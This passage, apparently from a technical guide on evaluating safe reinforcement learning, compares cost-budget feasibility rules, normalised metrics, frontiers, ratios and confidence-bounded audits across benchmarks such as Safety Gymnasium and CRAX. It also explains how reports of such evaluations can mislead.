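normalised violation = max(0, J_c − d) / max(10⁻⁶, J_c(PPO) − d)

normalised cost rate = cost rate / cost rate of PPO

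The cost rate is the total cost over training divided by the number of training steps. The 10⁻⁶ prevents division by zero on a task where PPO stays within budget.

For example, suppose PPO has a return of 20 and a mean cost of 125, and the budget is 25. A policy with a return of 10 and a mean cost of 45 then has a normalised return of 10/20 = 0.5 and a normalised violation of (45 − 25)/(125 − 25) = 0.2. Policies with mean costs of 15 and 25 both have a violation of zero, because unused budget doesn't count in a policy's favour.

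The cost rate includes all training costs, even those within the budget. Ray and colleagues argue that equal total costs usually mean equal danger, and that a rate allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. Their episodes last 1,000 steps, so a cost rate of 0.025 means an average cost of 25 per training episode. Over 10 million steps, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, that rate means 250,000 unsafe steps. They acknowledge that a run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one, and that a very long run can have a low rate despite a bad start.

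### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms on 18 tasks, with a budget of 25 and three seeds per task. TRPO and PPO did not account for the cost. The table gives the averages over all tasks at the end of training.

| Algorithm | Normalised return | Normalised violation | Normalised cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
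| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

TRPO had the highest return and the largest violation. CPO had more than three quarters of PPO's return but 59 percent of PPO's excess cost. TRPO-Lagrangian had less than a third of TRPO's return, but it ranks above both TRPO and CPO if a violation of 0.018 counts as zero. Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate.

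Ray and colleagues accept an average violation that is "within noise of zero", but they do not say how much noise they allow. Some allowance is necessary because the formula counts only costs above the budget. If a policy's true cost is exactly 25 and measurements of it have a standard error of 3, the average measured excess is about 1.2. On a task where PPO exceeds the budget by 100, that gives a violation of 0.012. But a small average can also hide a real problem, since a violation of 0.32 on one task and zero on the other 17 averages only 0.018.

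### The rule in later benchmarks

Later benchmarks also put safety before reward. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lists four criteria in order of importance: safety, reward, performance in conditions missing from the training data, and resistance to misleading records. The main results table in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) prints results over the cost limit in grey, results within it in black, and the highest reward within it in green.

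In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) present two methods in which each violation reduces the reward that the policy can collect from then on. The methods have no running cost budget, but when they were tested on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, the researchers still checked first whether each method met the benchmark's cost limit and then compared rewards among those that did. On a navigation task with a limit of 25, neither of their methods was feasible after one million training steps. After three million, one had a return of 18.1 and a cost of 23.3, with a stated spread of ±11.4. They call this feasible, but the spread is wide enough that some policies may well have been over the limit.

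In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues count a method as winning a task if it has the highest reward among the methods with a mean cost below 25. Of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, P3O won eight and FOCOPS six. PPO-Lagrangian won only two, although it was within budget more often than any other method. Even plain PPO won two, because its policies happened to stay within budget there. On such tasks the budget does not restrict the choice, so a comparison is a poor test of how well a method handles constraints.

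### Frontiers and ratios

Another approach is to plot every candidate's return against its mean cost and keep those that no other candidate beats on both. This frontier can be drawn without setting a budget, and it shows how much more return a larger budget would allow. However, it doesn't determine which policy to choose, and it always includes the candidate with the highest return, however dangerous that candidate is. An operator can mark the budget on the plot and choose the highest-return candidate within it, but this is the same as applying the feasibility rule. A good plot also shows the uncertainty in each cost, since a candidate that appears just within the budget may actually exceed it.

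A ratio does pick a winner without a budget. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, compare methods that learn from human demonstrations of safe behaviour without seeing the costs. They score each method against SAC, an algorithm that ignores safety:

ratio = percentage reduction in cost / percentage reduction in reward

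The table shows their results for a task in which a wheeled robot pushes a box.

| Method | Reward | Mean cost | Cost reduction | Reward reduction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.50 | 245 | – | – | – |
| SAC-GAIL | 0.76 | 88 | 64% | 49% | 1.30 |
| ICRL, second setting | 1.15 | 179 | 27% | 23% | 1.16 |
| SafeQIL | −0.62 | 57 | 77% | 141% | 0.54 |
| VICRL | −9.05 | 56 | 77% | 703% | 0.11 |

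If an operator had set a budget of 60, only SafeQIL and VICRL would be feasible, and the operator would choose SafeQIL for its higher reward. Ranking by the ratio instead puts SAC-GAIL first, with a cost of 88, and a method with a cost of 179 second. With a budget of 25, every method in the table would fail, but the ranking would still put one of them first. Papadopoulos and Vouros had no budget to apply, and they say that SafeQIL is better for applications that put strict safety first.

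The ratio can also favour candidates that barely reduce the cost. Suppose the unconstrained policy has a cost of 100 and the budget is 25. A candidate that gives up 1 percent of the reward to cut the cost by 2 percent has a ratio of 2, while one that gives up 50 percent of the reward to cut the cost by 95 percent has a ratio of 1.9. The first has a cost of 98 and the second a cost of 5, so only the second is within the budget.

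Papadopoulos and Vouros also calculated a second version of the ratio, which penalises methods whose results vary between seeds. On a button-pressing task, SAC-GAIL beat SafeQIL on the plain ratio, 0.68 to 0.64, but SafeQIL led on the adjusted one, 0.39 to 0.34. They relied on the adjusted ratio to name SafeQIL, their own method, the best on that task. They published both sets of figures, but a researcher who commits to one version in advance avoids the question of whether the results influenced the choice.

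### When a slight excess ranks below doing nothing

Under the feasibility rule, a policy that does useful work but slightly exceeds the budget ranks below even a policy that does nothing.

The CRAX results include cases similar to both parts of this objection. On the easiest level of a navigation task, PPO-Lagrangian won with a reward of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9, while FOCOPS earned 37.2 but went over budget with a cost of 25.1. Chance could easily have decided the winner, because the costs differ by only 0.2 and the 95 percent confidence intervals on this task, from ten seeds, extend about 5 percent either side of the mean, or roughly one unit of cost. In another task, a six-legged robot must walk while keeping its restricted feet off the ground. On the hardest level, P3O won with a reward of 0.1 because every other method within budget earned 0.0. The methods that earned 15 or more had costs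 above 100.

The first case calls for a noise margin declared beforehand. If repeated measurements differ by about 1, for instance, the researcher can announce that any measured cost up to 26 will count as within budget. FOCOPS would then win the navigation task. The margin should shrink as the number of test episodes grows, since otherwise it just enlarges the budget. It also creates a new cut-off at 26, where the same complaint can arise. An operator about to deploy a policy should instead put the margin below the limit, by requiring the upper bound on the cost to be within budget.

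The operator can rule out policies that do nothing by requiring a minimum return. This might be the return of the system already in use or of a simple fixed rule. If no candidate meets both the minimum and the budget, the operator chooses none. On the six-legged task, a minimum of 5 would have left no winner, which is a better description of how the methods performed than naming a winner with a return of 0.1.

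If the objection is that the budget is wrong, the operator should revise it openly and run a new test rather than waive it for one attractive candidate. If 25.1 is close enough to a budget of 25, then 25.2 is close enough to 25.1, and the same reasoning could justify any overrun.

The objection is stronger in research than in deployment. A method that earns a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 may need only a slightly lower training budget to become useful, while a method that does nothing may never become useful. A researcher deciding what to develop further should look at reward and cost as well as the ranking.

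### An audit of four candidates

In this invented audit, an operator has four finished policies, a budget of 25 on mean cost and an accepted risk of error of 5 percent. Each policy runs for 200 new episodes. With four candidates, a Bonferroni correction raises the factor in the upper bound from 1.645 to 2.24:

upper bound = mean cost + 2.24 × standard deviation / √200

| Candidate | Return | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Upper bound on mean cost | CVaR at 10% |
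|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 40 | 66.3 | 150 |
| B | 82 | 23 | 45 | 30.1 | 150 |
| C | 74 | 16 | 30 | 20.8 | 90 |
| D | 40 | 4 | 8 | 5.3 | 24 |

All four policies are on the frontier, because whenever one has a lower return than another, it also has a lower cost. The other rules do not all select the same policy.

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest return | A |
| Highest ratio of cost reduction to return reduction, relative to A | B |
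| Highest return with a measured mean cost of at most 25 | B |
| Highest return with an upper bound of at most 25 | C |
| Highest return with a measured CVaR at 10% of at most 25 | D |

A is clearly over budget, since even the lower bound on its mean cost is 53.7. B's measured mean is within budget, but its true mean could be anywhere from 15.9 to 30.1, so the test is inconclusive. If its mean and standard deviation stayed the same, B would need about 2,500 episodes to pass. The operator may decide that 8 more units of return are worth a larger test, but that test needs fresh episodes and its own share of the 5 percent risk.

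Under the mean limit, the operator should therefore choose C, which returns 26 units less than A. If randomising is acceptable, mixing B and C is slightly better. The four upper bounds hold simultaneously with 95 percent confidence, so they also bound any mixture of the policies. Running B in 45 percent of episodes and C in the rest gives an upper bound of 0.45 × 30.1 + 0.55 × 20.8, or just under 25, and a return of 77.6.

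The case for C depends on the normal approximation behind the factor of 2.24. C's worst 20 episodes account for more than half of its total cost, so the approximation may be poor. If an episode can cost up to 1,000, none of the four candidates would pass under the more cautious Bernstein bound after 200 episodes, and C would need nearly 1,800.

Only D meets a CVaR limit of 25, and it earns little more than half of C's return. The evidence for D is also weak, because its CVaR of 24 is an average over 20 episodes with no allowance for error. If the safety cost of one of those episodes had been 21 higher, the CVaR would be just over 25 and D would fail too. An operator who wants a tail limit needs more episodes before approving D. With a CVaR limit of 100, C would also pass as measured.

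The choice between C and D depends on whether total harm or harm in the worst episodes matters more. The operator cannot determine this from the table and should have decided it before the test.

### What the report should contain

Somebody outside the project should be able to repeat the decision from the report. For that, the report needs:

- the definition of the cost, including anything the operator excluded, with the budget, the kind of limit, the accepted risk of error and the date on which somebody fixed them
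- the number of policies and checkpoints that existed, the number of seeds, the amount of tuning each method received, and the candidates that the operator dropped before the final test
- the exact version of each policy, with or without its randomness and any runtime filter, together with the mix of starting states and the number of test episodes
- the return, mean cost, standard deviation, confidence bounds and CVaR of every candidate, in the original units and separately for each scenario
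- harm during training, and any harm that the cost does not count
- the decision and the reason for rejecting each of the other candidates

The report should include the rejected candidates because the evidence for the chosen policy depends on them. A reader who sees only C's results cannot tell whether the right factor is 1.645, 2.24 or something larger. The rejected candidates also show how much return is lost by staying within the budget, which is 26 units in the audit. Without that figure, the people who set the budget cannot judge whether it is too strict. The report should also distinguish A, which is over budget, from B, which may be within it.

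Tuning can change the ranking. Tomilin and colleagues lowered one setting, which limits how far each update may move the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. On a box-pushing task, this raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS, while costs stayed close to the budget. A supplier can therefore move a method up the ranking by tuning it carefully and leaving its rivals at their default settings.

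Results from too few seeds can be misleading. In the CRAX tests, the 95 percent interval extended about 40 percent either side of the mean with three seeds and 22 percent with five. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. A narrow interval from three seeds is therefore weak evidence that a method is reliable.

The choice can also depend on whether the cost limit is strict and how costs are rounded. On the hardest level of a CRAX task in which a robot arm reaches for a target, CRPO had a reward of 140.0 and a printed cost of 25.0, but FOCOPS won with a reward of 125.4 and a cost of 24.2. A win requires a cost below 25, and the rounded figure doesn't show whether CRPO was slightly over or slightly under. The report should state whether a cost of exactly d passes and give costs to enough digits to check.

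A second safety measure can show harm that the cost doesn't count. *SafeExplorer* (2026) tested a four-legged robot with a budget for the number of steps outside a safe region. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both met that budget, but their robots fell at least 12 and 9 times as often, respectively, as the one trained with the paper's method. If a report gave only the budgeted cost, readers would see that both policies were feasible but not how often the robots fell.

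### How a report can mislead

The simplest way to make a policy look safe is to set the budget after seeing the results. In the audit, an operator who wanted B could come up with a reason for a limit of 31. The date in the report guards against this if outsiders can confirm it.

Even when a policy is accurately reported as safe, the label means little without the cost limit. Two papers that use the benchmark from Liu and colleagues divide cost by the limit and call a policy safe if the result is at most 1. On the benchmark's Safety-Gymnasium tasks, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) sets the limit at 10, while *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 20, 40 and 80. A policy with a mean cost of 15 would score 1.5 in the first paper and at most 0.75 in the second.

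An average across tasks can hide how often a method exceeds the cost limit. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a method called CDT had an average cost of 1.01 times the limit over 15 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. It was over the limit on nine of them, by between 12 and 68 percent, but very low costs on a few others pulled the average down. Another method, which imitates only safe records, averaged 0.60 times the limit but was still over it on two tasks. Each of these figures is also an average over three different limits, so a method could fail at the strictest limit and pass at the looser ones without the table showing it.

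Average returns have the same weakness. TRPO-Lagrangian's 0.331 in the 2019 results is the mean of 0.565 for the simplest robot, 0.374 for a wheeled one and 0.054 for a four-legged one. Someone who wanted to deploy the four-legged robot could not tell from the overall average that its policies earned almost nothing.

A table of finished policies also leaves out harm during training. Among the four methods that Tomilin and colleagues compared, P3O, which won the most CRAX tasks, had the largest overruns during training on seven of the eight easiest-level tasks. On a running task, its average overrun across training was larger than the budget itself. Its final cost on that task was 19.3, so the final results don't show these overruns. They do no damage in a simulator, but they would be a reason to reject the method for training on a real robot.

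The cost rate would reveal some of this harm, but it does not distinguish brief lapses from long ones. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) give an example of two paths with similar total costs whose longest unbroken runs of unsafe steps are eight and three. Their proposed measure divides the longest such run in each training episode by the episode's length, takes the largest value in each batch of episodes, and averages these values over a stretch of training, such as the first third. This suits harms that build up with continuous exposure, such as overheating. It would miss a single violent collision, which counts as a run of one step, so it should supplement the cost rate.

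Finally, a report can combine the return of one checkpoint with the cost of another. At one point in its training cycle, the delivery robot earned 7.84 per trip and spent 3.2 minutes in the pedestrian zone. At another, it earned 4.96 and spent 0.8 minutes there. A report that gave the best return and the lowest cost would describe a robot that earns 7.84 with 0.8 minutes, although no policy within the 2-minute budget can earn more than 6.4. One table in *SafeExplorer* has a milder version of this problem because it averages reward over the last 10 percent of training and cost over the last 5 percent. If a policy becomes more cautious near the end, the reward average includes a riskier period that the cost average leaves out. The return and cost of a candidate should come from the same saved policy and the same test episodes.
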